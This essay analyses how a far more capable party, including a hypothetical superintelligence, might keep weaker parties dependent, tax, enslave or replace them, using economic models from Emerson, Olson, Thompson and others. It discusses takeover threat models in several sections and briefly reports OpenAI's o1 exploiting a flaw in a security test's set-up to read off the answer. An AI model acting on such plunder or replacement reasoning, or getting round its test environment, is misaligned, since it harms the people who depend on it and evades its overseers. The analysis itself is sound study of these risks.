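# When a far more capable agent keeps weaker parties dependent on it

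## What it means to keep someone dependent

One party depends on another when it does better with that party than it could without it. Patients depend on doctors, small countries depend on large trading partners, and many people depend on AI systems for work they used to do themselves. When one party is also far more capable than the other, meaning far better at achieving a wide range of goals, how it treats the dependence largely determines what happens to the weaker party. The stronger party can keep the weaker one dependent, help it until it can manage alone, neglect it, or replace it by getting elsewhere what the weaker party used to supply.

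People have long asked which conditions lead to each of these four outcomes under empires, masters and teachers. The question now applies to artificial intelligence too, in both directions, because people hold power over AI systems today and AI systems may come to hold power over people.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation, so saying that someone has power is empty unless you say over whom. He therefore objected to ranking people by how powerful they are. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, so A has it even when A asks for nothing. He held that this power equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence grows with how much B wants the things A controls, and shrinks as those things become easier for B to get elsewhere, after allowing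 for the drawbacks of doing so. Emerson left open exactly how these two factors combine.

Emerson's main illustration is about two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to play. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B wants company just as much as before, but A now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicted that A would slowly start getting its way.

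Emerson listed four changes that would even out the power between A and B again. B can come to want less of what A offers, or find another source for it. A can come to want more of what B offers, or lose its own alternatives, as an employer does when the workers organise. Keeping someone dependent mostly means hindering their search for another source. Emerson also noticed that weaker parties sometimes change their values until the demands on them stop hurting. He counted this separately because it makes B's life easier without changing A's power.

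### The outside option

B's outside option is the best it can get without A. A simple measure of B's dependence is how much better off B is with A than with this outside option. Rusbult (1980) compared personal relationships with their best alternatives in much the same way, by the difference between the rewards and drawbacks of each. The political scientist David Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, traced the idea back through several centuries of writing on trade and found that dependence had usually meant what a party would lose by breaking off a relationship. He quoted the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1945 that a country's gain from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped.

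Suppose B gets 100 with A and could get 80 elsewhere. The numbers stand for how much B values each situation, so they already include how badly B wants what A has. B's dependence is 20. A can change it in several ways:

| | B's value with A | B's outside option | B's dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| A gives B more | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| A cuts B's alternative | 100 | 40 | 60 |
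| A teaches B | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Giving B more doubles the dependence, but it would be odd to complain about that. B is better off by 20 and can still leave for the same 80. If A turns greedy later, B will leave once A offers less than 80. When A cuts the alternative, B still has 100 that day and may not notice the change. But A can now reduce what B gets to just above 40 without giving B a reason to leave. Only cutting the alternative counts as keeping B dependent, because A has acted in order to hold B's outside option down.

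A can also keep B dependent by withholding help. Suppose A could teach B with little effort, raising B's outside option to 95, but refuses because B would be harder to hold with a better alternative. A is then keeping B dependent, even though it has taken nothing away. If A refuses because teaching would take too much effort, or simply never thought of it, that is closer to neglect. The distinction depends largely on A's reason, which an outsider often can't determine.

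The same numbers can illustrate the other outcomes. A helps B become independent by raising B's outside option until B loses little or nothing by leaving. If A neglects B, B gets the outside option of 80, assuming it still exists. If A replaces B, B may end up with well below 80, since whatever A uses in B's place may also compete for the jobs or customers B was counting on elsewhere.

This measure of dependence does not measure whether the relation is good. Someone who gets 30 from a miserable job and would get 10 without it is exactly as dependent as someone who gets 100 from a job and would get 80 without it. Baldwin made a similar point about arms races, which neither side enjoys but both continue because they expect the alternative to be worse.

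### Dependence that arises and dependence that someone keeps up

Dependence often grows without anyone intending it. If B gets 120 from A, B may stop practising whatever used to earn the 80. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's principle to AI assistants that remember a person's commitments and preferences. People let the assistant remember for them because it is convenient. Over time they become less able to manage without the assistant's memory, while the assistant becomes able to work without theirs. The dependence deepens if they would lose the accumulated history by switching to a rival service.

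To judge whether the company behind the assistant has kept its users dependent, we need to know why their history won't transfer. The company may not have got round to writing an export function, or it may have written one and removed it after seeing customers leave. Users can't take their history with them in either case. A fair test is whether the company would act differently if it didn't care what alternatives its users had.

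A designer can also aim to make people more independent. *AI as Relational Translator* (2026) proposes a system that would help people through cross-cultural misunderstandings by teaching principles instead of handing out solutions, and would reduce its help over time. Its measures of success would be less reliance on AI and more offline connection. The proposal leaves open whether such a system would work.

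### Domination and mutual need

Dependence is different from domination, which philosophers who follow Philip Pettit define as exposure to someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it. The two often occur together. Frank Lovett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) covers, argued in his early work that a worker who can easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on the present one for domination to occur. But either can occur without the other. A dialysis patient depends completely on the clinic, yet the clinic may have no legal way to refuse treatment on a whim. Andreas Schmidt's example in the same entry has two equally fast gunslingers in a place without law. Schmidt says they dominate each other because each could kill the other at any moment, although neither provides anything the other would miss.

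Dependence can also be mutual. Baldwin retells Norman Angell's story of two men in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown as well. Each needs the other too much to use force. Emerson defined a power advantage as A's power over B minus B's power over A, and he would call this relation balanced because neither man has an advantage. He stressed that the parties in a balanced relation still have power over each other. Two parties who would each lose 60 by parting can demand far more of each other than two who would each lose 5. Gulati and Sytch (2007) made the same distinction in research on firms, treating joint dependence between companies as separate from one company's advantage over another.

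So a large gap in capability doesn't determine who needs whom. The rower in the boat could be ten times as clever as the bailer and would still need him, because one person with two hands can't row and bail at once.

### Capability and power

Capability and power also differ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence to an acquaintance as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, and the acquaintance asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had defined power by mistake. He argued that real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate, and that skill at abstract reasoning is a poor guide to who has it. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. A reader replied that this shouldn't reassure anyone, because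 an AI system that can copy itself and share memories between copies is already something like a large group of people cooperating.

Superintelligence here means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Some writers use a stricter definition. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), for example, describes it as intelligence that surpasses the sum of human intelligence. Both definitions are about capability rather than power, so a superintelligence with no money, no legal rights and an operator who can switch it off would have very little power, at least at first.

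Emerson's principle suggests one way for that to change without any scheming. People give work to whoever does it best. If they then let their other ways of doing it decay, they come to depend on that party, which by Emerson's equation gains power over them.

### Power in two directions

At present, developers hold the more obvious power. They control the computing hardware that an AI system runs on, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that cutting an AI agent off from computing power ends that agent. Whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it can achieve and ultimately over what it chooses. If the developer withholds those resources, the agent has almost no alternative. Emerson's other variable, how much the agent wants anything the developer controls, determines whether this makes it dependent in his sense. To count as wanting resources, *How to Count AIs* requires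 only that the agent can recognise that it won't reach its goals without them. Developers also help shape those goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for instance, sets out the values and priorities the company wants its model Claude to weigh.

An AI system's power over an organisation that depends on it would look less like command. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Each side can have power over the other at the same time. A hospital might be able to shut down its scheduling system in a minute, but be unable to run its wards the next morning without it.

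Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a different outcome. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they separate capability from power and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. They may be right about who holds the controls, but the hospital also holds them and has no tolerable way to use them.

### Rewards and patience

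Developers shape AI systems partly by training them with rewards. A human rater or a program scores what the system produces, such as an answer or a step in a longer task, and this score is the reward. The training software then slightly adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and repeats the process a huge number of times. This works even if nobody tells the system what the score is for. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour the designers never had in mind.

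Small changes to the scoring rule can change which forecasts earn the most. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, works through a case where an event happens eight times in ten and the rule rewards a forecast in proportion to the probability it gave the actual outcome. A system that always puts 100 percent on the likelier result earns 0.8 on average, while one that gives the accurate answer, 80 percent, earns 0.68. (The source gives 0.64, which leaves out the small reward when the unlikely result occurs.) So training favours overconfidence. If the rule scores the logarithm of the probability instead, 80 percent becomes the best answer.

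If a tutoring program is scored on how often pupils come back, training may strengthen habits that keep them coming back. Training wouldn't reward those habits if the program were scored on what pupils can do alone afterwards. When we say a machine keeps someone dependent "because" of something, the reason can therefore lie in its training. The system might hold back help because doing so was rewarded, even if nobody planned it.

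How far ahead the stronger party looks matters too. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the value of a gain for each period it is delayed. With a factor of 0.9, 100 next year is worth 90 today, and 100 the year after is worth 81. Designers of reward training also use a discount factor when a system's choices affect its rewards over many steps.

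In the earlier example, B gets 100 with A and 80 elsewhere, so A could charge B up to 20 a year before leaving became the better choice. If B offers A a single payment of 150 for the knowledge that would make B independent, A's choice depends on its discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, 20 a year forever is worth 200 to A, so A refuses and keeps B dependent. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 40, so A takes the 150.

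Patience can also give A a reason to teach B. Suppose B has no money to offer and teaching B would cost A 50 now, but an independent B would trade with A on terms worth 30 a year to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, teaching is worth 250 to A after the cost, compared with 200 for continuing to collect 20 a year from a dependent B. With a factor of 0.5, teaching is worth only 10 and keeping B dependent is worth 40.

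## Whether the stronger party needs what the weaker party produces

In the last example A profited from B every year, so A had a reason to keep B going even if it cared nothing for B. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (first circulated in 2025, revised June 2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks how well such a reason would protect people from a superintelligence. He assumes a system that gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This takes zinc, which people own and the system can either buy or steal. Thompson works through four cases, weakening people's position each time.

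### People who can punish the system, or leave it

In the mildest case, governments can still hurt the system by fining it, capping its electricity or computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The system would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. The outcome therefore depends on whether people would carry out the threat, and in Thompson's model they do so only when they would lose less by punishing the system than by tolerating the theft. Suppose they would lose 10 by tolerating it. If they would lose 6 by recovering the zinc and punishing the system, they would do it, and the system, foreseeing this, buys. If they would lose 15, they let the theft go and the system steals. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. His model has only one encounter, though,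 and a government that expects more thefts may well punish the first one at a loss to discourage the rest.

Now suppose the system is too strong for any government to punish, but has equally strong rivals nearby. People can move part of their zinc production into a rival's territory, which is their outside option. If the local system steals everything, they leave for good and it collects less in every later period. It may do better to skim, taking little enough that moving isn't worth the trouble.

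This works only if people would lose less under the rival than by staying and being robbed. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be kinder, or have a comparative advantage in stealing. He accepts that people lose this exit if the systems collude. His model does not let the local system block the exit by itself. But a system that lives off people who could leave has an obvious motive to keep them dependent, for example by making sure they own nothing they could carry away.

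### People who are trapped

In Thompson's third case, there is nowhere to go. If the system takes everything, people lose most of their reason to produce more zinc. The system can instead tax them, which here means taking a smaller amount every period and giving nothing in return.

Call S what the system gets the first time it takes everything, s what it can take in each later period from people who have mostly stopped producing, and T what it collects each period by taxing. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. With a discount factor of δ, the two plans are worth:

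- Taxing forever: T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)
- Taking everything: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

The numerator is what the system gives up today by taxing instead of taking everything, and the denominator is how much its takings fall after it takes everything. With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 2, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75, and both plans are worth 16 at that discount factor. A more patient system, with a factor of 0.9, gets 40 from taxing and 28 from taking everything. At 0.5, the system takes everything, because that gets it 12 and taxing gets it 8.

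Working hard after being robbed can hurt people, because the more they produce, the more patient the system has to be before it leaves them anything. If they produced nothing after a robbery, s would be 0 and the threshold would fall to 0.6. If they produced enough for the system to take 3 a period, the threshold would rise to about 0.86.

Thompson took this logic from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, describes reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson's explanation was that a roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a stationary bandit, who expects to be collecting from the same people next year, leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and keeps other thieves away.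 He compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, as opposed to a wolf. (Ranchers do slaughter cattle, at the point where the animals are worth more as meat.)

Olson also worked out how much such a ruler would help his subjects. If he collects a third of any increase in their income, he pays the whole cost of a road but gets only a third of the benefit, so he builds it only if it raises their income by at least three times its cost. A road that costs 100 and raises their income by 250 would bring him about 83, so he doesn't build it. His subjects go without the road even though he has no wish to suppress them. By the distinctions drawn earlier, this is neglect, and it can be severe even when a ruler behaves exactly as Thompson hopes a superintelligence would.

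Olson's argument depends on patience as much as Thompson's does. A ruler concerned only with the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Olson thought this gave subjects a reason to mean it when they said "long live the king." Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can restore itself from backups. But Olson's rulers were often short-sighted because they might lose power, and a superintelligence could face that risk too. If it expected its developers to retrain it next month, or a rival to overtake it, it would have little reason to protect next year's zinc supply.

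Thompson warns, for the same reason, against building AI systems that care only about the near future. Other researchers have proposed building such systems because they might seek less power and resist shutdown less. The two views are compatible, since a short-sighted system may be less likely to reach a position where it can rob everyone but more likely to do so if it gets there.

The economist Tyler Cowen never found Olson's argument fully convincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objected that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximising business, and that Stalin and Mao did not behave like one. Thompson has a partial answer, because he expects any system with a goal to look for the most efficient way to reach it. His paperclip maker has no ideology to impose and no grudges, but it would tax people only for as long as taxing them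 was the most efficient way to get zinc.

### Enslavement and promises

Thompson thinks enslavement fits the trapped case with little change. He defines enslavement as owning someone's output without paying the market price for it. A patient owner would still want productive people, so it would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these increased the output it could extract over the long run. It would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty, since torture lowers output.

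That leaves room for a good deal of cruelty that isn't gratuitous, and it leaves open what kind of education people would get. Teaching people to mine raises the owner's income, but teaching them to run a mine without the owner might end it. Thompson's model doesn't distinguish between these lessons, because the trapped people in it have no outside option that a lesson could improve. An owner whose captives might one day manage alone would have a reason to teach them how to mine but not how to run the mine.

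Olson argued that hunting and gathering societies had little or no incentive to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. So low productivity can protect people from being captured, but not from someone who wants their land.

Thompson adds that a superintelligence might choose to limit itself, with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people invest more when they trust that they will keep the proceeds. Olson doubted such promises because an autocrat by definition faces no judge he can't overrule, so his subjects can never fully believe him. A system strong enough to trap everyone would have the same problem, unless it could somehow give up the ability to break its word.

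### One chance to take

In Thompson's last case, the system gets only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many other systems have competing claims on the same zinc. With no later dealings to consider, it will take any large surplus people produce, so they produce only enough to live on.

The system can now steal what little there is, go elsewhere, or pay people in advance to produce more. Thompson assumes that stealing so little isn't worth the effort. Buying zinc is worth E to the system, and ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth I. The system pays in advance when its discount factor for the short wait is at least I/E. If E is 5 and I is 3, the factor must be at least 0.6. A less patient system ignores people, who then live at subsistence level. Thompson adapted the idea from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

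The threat to produce nothing extra is believable, because nobody wants to produce goods that will be stolen. The threat would fail against a system that could force people to work, as Thompson's enslaving system does. Whether it works also depends on how much the system would gain by ignoring people. If ignoring them brought the system 4.9, it would pay them only if its discount factor were at least 0.98. If ignoring them brought 6, the system would never pay, however patient it was.

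Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is short-sighted. But each of his cases also assumes that people produce something the system can't get more easily without them. He briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests people might bribe it to stop, and that the worse the damage, the harder they would try to find something to offer. They would certainly try, but it is difficult to see what they could offer a system that already has everything it needs.

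### Adding the option to replace people

Thompson's model has no option to replace people, but it is easy to add one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can either tax people for 4 a period, as before, or pay a one-off cost to build machines that bring in 8 a period, starting the next period. It can't do both, because the machines need the same mines and energy that people now use.

Replacement is worth 8δ/(1 − δ) minus the one-off cost. It beats taxing when that cost is below (8δ − 4)/(1 − δ):

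| Discount factor | Tax people forever | Take everything | Replace people, before the cost | Replacing beats taxing if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | never |
| 0.75 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 72 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 48 | 152 | 72 |

At a discount factor of 0.75, where Thompson's system starts to prefer taxing people to plundering them, it prefers to replace them only if replacement costs less than 8. At 0.95, it prefers replacement at any cost below 72. A more patient system will accept a much higher upfront cost in exchange for continuing returns, so the same patience that protected people from plunder can lead the system to replace them.

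If replacing people costs 40, an impatient system (with a discount factor below 0.75) takes everything, a very patient one (above about 0.92) replaces people, and one in between keeps taxing them. That middle range shrinks as machines get cheaper and, with these numbers, disappears when the cost falls to 8. A system could also tax people for decades while waiting for the cost to fall, and until then it would look just like Thompson's rational autocrat.

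If the machines could use other mines and other energy, the system would collect 4 from people and 8 from machines and would have no reason to remove anyone. So whether people are in danger depends partly on whether they hold resources the machines could use.

Developers already have a similar option with the AI systems they run. They usually depend on a model's output only until a newer model does the same work better or more cheaply, and switching customers to the new one costs them little. An AI system's usefulness today therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will keep running it.

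### Comparative advantage

Thompson does give a reason why people would still produce something worth having. He argues in a footnote that even if a superintelligence were better than people at making zinc, it might gain more by leaving the zinc to them and using its thinking to design nanomachines or do interstellar engineering. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous.

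*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives another example. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and 10,000 to make a cat video. An AI system needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video, so it is far better at both. But making a video uses the energy the AI system could have spent on four hamburgers, while the person could have made only one hamburger instead. Suppose the person trades one video for two of the AI system's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI system gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both would gain at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video.

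The AI system gains a little from trading with the person, but it would gain far more by taking the person's 10,000 joules, which it could use to make 500 cat videos.

The same post illustrates the strength of the temptation with an example in which the person makes 100 videos a day and the universe lasts only one day. According to the post, the AI system would try to seize the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure assumes that a failed attempt would lose the system only about as much energy as it takes to make one video. If failure also ended the day's trade, the system would lose the 1,000 joules it was saving, enough for 50 videos. It would then need about a one in 1,000 chance of success, which is still a small chance.

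Who owns the energy matters even if everyone obeys the law. A person who owned 10,000 joules would do better to sell them to the AI system than to make a video with them. The system could turn them into 2,000 hamburgers, so it would gain even if it gave the person 1,000 hamburgers in exchange. A person who had to buy the energy would be bidding against a system that can make 500 videos with the energy the person needs to make one. In this example, people get rich by owning energy, and their ability to work is worth almost nothing.

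*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade adds no security for people who don't already have some other protection. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's theorem assumes each country could choose to be left alone, since it compares trading with being on their own. The post changes Ricardo's example so that England conquers Portugal and a dictator rules both. The dictator should still have each country make what it is relatively good at, but the Portuguese gain only if the dictator wants them to, because their alternative is now death.

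### Wages that don't cover upkeep

Even without force, people could lose their livelihood while keeping their comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that there will always be some task it is most efficient to give to people, but that this task may not pay enough to live on.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, machines take over all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, and people may keep some of the rest. Wages move towards the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work. Suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's bookkeeping for 10 cents' worth of computing. Nobody with access to the machine will pay a person much more than 10 cents for that hour, however high the demand for bookkeeping. Whether a person can live on that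 wage depends on the price of food and rent, and the machines may be driving up the price of land.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* bases its case for human work on what else computing power could do. A radiologist keeps the tasks that need a lot of context because the computing power needed for them could diagnose thousands of other scans instead. But the article accepts that the lower limit on wages falls as computing gets cheaper. If there is enough computing power to read every scan and also do the radiologist's tasks, using it for both sacrifices almost nothing.

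Thompson's footnote depends on attention being scarce, since his superintelligence leaves the zinc to people because its attention is needed elsewhere. A system that can copy itself may not be short of attention. It is more likely to be short of the energy and materials its copies run on, which people also use.

Working with people also takes time and effort, and it can make the result worse. In the discussion under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, one reader asks at what price you should let a toddler with nothing better to do cook a dinner for which you have bought $77 of ingredients. You would still have to supervise, check the result, wait much longer and probably eat something worse, so the help could easily be worth less than nothing. The reader suspects that people would be in the toddler's position with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite early evidence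 in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Teams of people and computers now play chess worse than computers alone, and doctors working with an AI system often diagnose less accurately than the system does by itself. These cases show that human help can make a result worse, but they don't test comparative advantage, which is about people taking over a separate job and leaving the machine free for another.

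### Ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to a common reason for doubting that a superintelligence would trade with us, which is that we don't trade with ants. Grace thinks the doubters misunderstand why we don't.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, points out that ants could do plenty that we would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase off other insects, or leave our kitchens when asked. She estimates that an ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million would need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar if they accept it. She allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging for themselves. She calculates from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that such a colony could move about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner in America costs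 around $35 an hour.

We can't force ants to do most of the work they could do for us; we can only kill them and take their dirt. Grace argues that we don't hire them because we can't explain what we want or promise to pay for it. AI systems can already talk to us, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

Some people reply that language wouldn't be enough. An ant that could talk still couldn't tell you whether a foreign navy was building submarines, because it doesn't know what a submarine is. Grace answers that useful deals don't need many shared ideas. A deal like "Leave the house and we won't poison you" would save both sides a lot of trouble.

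Grace refutes the claim that a large enough gap in power rules out trade, but she gives much less support for the claim that people would have something to sell. Ants can do things that we can't, but Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. We would then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us, though we could still move out of their way.

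### Horses

According to If Anyone Builds It's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, the horse population fell by more than 80 percent after peaking around 1910, as horses lost most of their work. They remained useful for some farm work and for sport. It argues that the remaining horses are kept mostly because people like them, and that there would be even fewer if someone had invented a cheaper, more lovable artificial horse.

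A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* puts the number of horses in America at 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and around 6.65 million now. The population fell by about 78 percent, then partly recovered. Owners could reduce it by breeding fewer horses, without slaughtering millions of healthy ones.

A working horse has to earn more than it costs to keep. Tractors reduced what horses could earn. They also made feed cheaper to grow, which should have helped, but they did little to reduce the cost of stabling, vets and the farmer's time. Those remaining costs may be why farmers stopped keeping working horses. The horses had no say because they couldn't leave, buy land or learn other work.

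*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) compares people with horses because many readers had raised the comparison against Tabarrok's earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. The discussion of that essay gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses. Engines could do almost exactly what horses did, but AI systems and people are less interchangeable. People, unlike horses, can use new tools to become more productive. People also own the AI systems, so they can spend the proceeds on things other people make.

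The first reason is a forecast, and it fails if AI systems come to do everything people can. The second helps only if a person with a tool does better than the tool alone, which is no longer true in chess. The third reason is the strongest, because it doesn't require anyone's work to be competitive. Someone who owns a share of a machine economy can pay a human violin teacher even if a machine would teach better. But it assumes that people control the machines and their output, and Thompson's trapped people have lost that control.

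### Sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against people who hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. He has said for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so leaving a gap to let sunlight reach us would reduce the energy the system collected by the same fraction. That fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's wealth, about $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

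People might offer to pay for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault wanted a biscuit that badly, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage, and gives an example in which two imaginary countries both save labour by trading hot dogs and buns. But he sees no reason to think that people could turn $77 of sunlight into something a superintelligence values more than what it could make from the same light itself.

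Arnault does give money to charity, as several readers pointed out, and a superintelligence that cared about people even slightly might spare them. That would be kindness, and Yudkowsky is arguing only that the size of the solar system gives no protection without it. He agrees that keeping people alive could be cheap. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing food in fields takes far more.)

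Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the system wanting all the sunlight it can get. A system content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky expects AI companies to keep building more persistent systems because those solve harder problems and sell better. His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1, in which the computer o1 was supposed to break into failed to start because of a bug. The model found another flaw in the test set-up, used it to start the computer, and read off the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes systems persistent, but weaker evidence that they will want ever more of everything, since o1 was trying to finish one limited task.

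### Whether taking costs more than trading

The usual reply to all these arguments is that the stronger party does better by trading than by going to war. Workers earn far more than $77 a week from billionaires without relying on anyone's generosity. Some countries have almost no army, and their much stronger neighbours still buy from them instead of invading. On this view, AI systems would develop within an existing system of property and contracts, and most of them would find it easier to get rich within that system than to overthrow it.

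Countries differ from superintelligences in ways that discourage conquest. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that hardly any country is better than another at everything, and that most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure. An invader would damage both and then have to win over the people. Leaders also avoid risks, face public opinion and rarely plan for the next thousand years. An attacker who wanted only the land and sunlight, and had something better to put there, would lose much less by fighting.

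If we could bargain with mosquitoes, we might offer them a steady supply of cattle blood if they stopped biting, and that could well be cheaper than trying to wipe them out. Better technology might not change this, because it could make the blood cheaper as well as the extermination. But we would have to supply the blood every year, whereas we would only have to exterminate them once. As in the replacement example, a patient enough party will prefer a one-off cost to a stream of payments.

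A stronger reason for peace is that AI systems may need property rights to deal with each other. If they robbed people today, any of them might fear being robbed next. They might draw the line somewhere other than between people and machines, for instance between those who work and those who merely own things. If there are billions of them with different aims, they could also find it very hard to organise a joint seizure. The opposing view is that systems this capable would be good at organising, and could work out in advance that robbing people wouldn't set a precedent that hurt them later. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that a superintelligence might spare people to show other superintelligences that it can be trusted. Another reader replies that superintelligences might see people as no more capable of making deals than rocks, in which case sparing people would prove nothing.

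### Which disagreements are about facts

Thompson and Yudkowsky start from almost the same superintelligence, which is acquisitive, far stronger than people and indifferent to them. They disagree about whether human output would be worth more to it than the resources people use up. This is a factual question, though the answer can change over time. We can compare the cost of having a machine do a given job with the cost of keeping a person alive. If people stayed cheaper for some important work, Thompson's tax would make sense for as long as that lasted. Grace also expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, but doesn't say when that would end.

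How much an attacker would use up or lose in a takeover is also a question of fact, but there is much less evidence on it. Wars between countries are a poor guide if the attacker doesn't need the population afterwards. The amount would depend on things nobody has built yet, including whatever defences people and other AI systems might have by then.

Other disagreements come from different assumptions. Tabarrok's side describes people spending what their AI systems earn, which assumes that property rights survive. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* assumes that a superintelligence can take whatever it wants. Both can be right about what follows from their assumptions. Evidence about wages won't settle which assumption holds, because a person could lose every job to machines and still live well on dividends, or be the world's best zinc miner and have the zinc taken away.

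## How a teacher gains by teaching slowly

Unlike the trapped people in Thompson's model, most weaker parties can leave, so a stronger party that wants to keep them has to make staying worthwhile. A teacher can do that by always having something left to teach. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, the economists Garicano and Rayo (2013) worked out how slowly a teacher who cares only about her own income would teach.

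### An expert and a novice with no money

In their model, an expert could teach a novice everything she knows at once, at no cost to herself. The knowledge is general, so the novice could use it anywhere. Teaching this way would produce the most for the two of them together, but the expert would earn nothing, because the novice can't pay in advance or borrow the money, and no court will enforce a promise to pay later. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Luis Rayo imagines a famous chef who would want five million dollars to drop everything and train someone. If the chef taught first and asked for the money afterwards, the novice could open his own restaurant and keep his earnings.

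The expert first teaches the novice a little for free, which lets him produce something. He then works for her without pay because she will teach him more if he stays. He can leave at any time and take what he has learned with him, so she has to teach just fast enough to keep him from leaving.

### The best length of training

Suppose someone who knows everything produces 1 unit of output a year. Both parties discount the future at an interest rate r, so a gain that arrives s years from now is worth e^(−rs) times the same gain today, where e is about 2.718. Producing 1 unit a year forever is worth 1/r, or 20 years' output if r is 5 percent.

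Let training last T years, and let k(t) be what the novice could produce each year with what he knows after t years. At that point he can choose between:

- leaving, which is worth k(t)/r
- working unpaid until training ends, which is worth e^(−r(T−t))/r, because he gets 1/r but has to wait T − t years for it

He stays as long as k(t) is no more than e^(−r(T−t)). The expert receives his output, so she wants him to know as much as possible without leaving. She therefore sets:

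k(t) = e^(−r(T−t))

His output grows at the interest rate until it reaches 1. To find what the output of year t is worth to the expert at the start, multiply it by e^(−rt). This gives e^(−rT), whatever t is. The novice produces more in later years, but the expert waits longer for it, and the two effects cancel out. Over T years her total gain is:

T × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives her more years of his output, but he has to know less throughout. The derivative of her payoff with respect to T is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero when T = 1/r. Then k(0) = 1/e, so her first free lesson brings him to about 37 percent of full output. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the 1/e rule in the published version of the paper.

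The 2013 paper divides time into periods and finds a best length of 1 + 1/|ln δ|, where δ is the discount factor. Since δ equals e^(−r), this is 1 + 1/r. The extra period is needed because the novice must produce something before he can pay with it.

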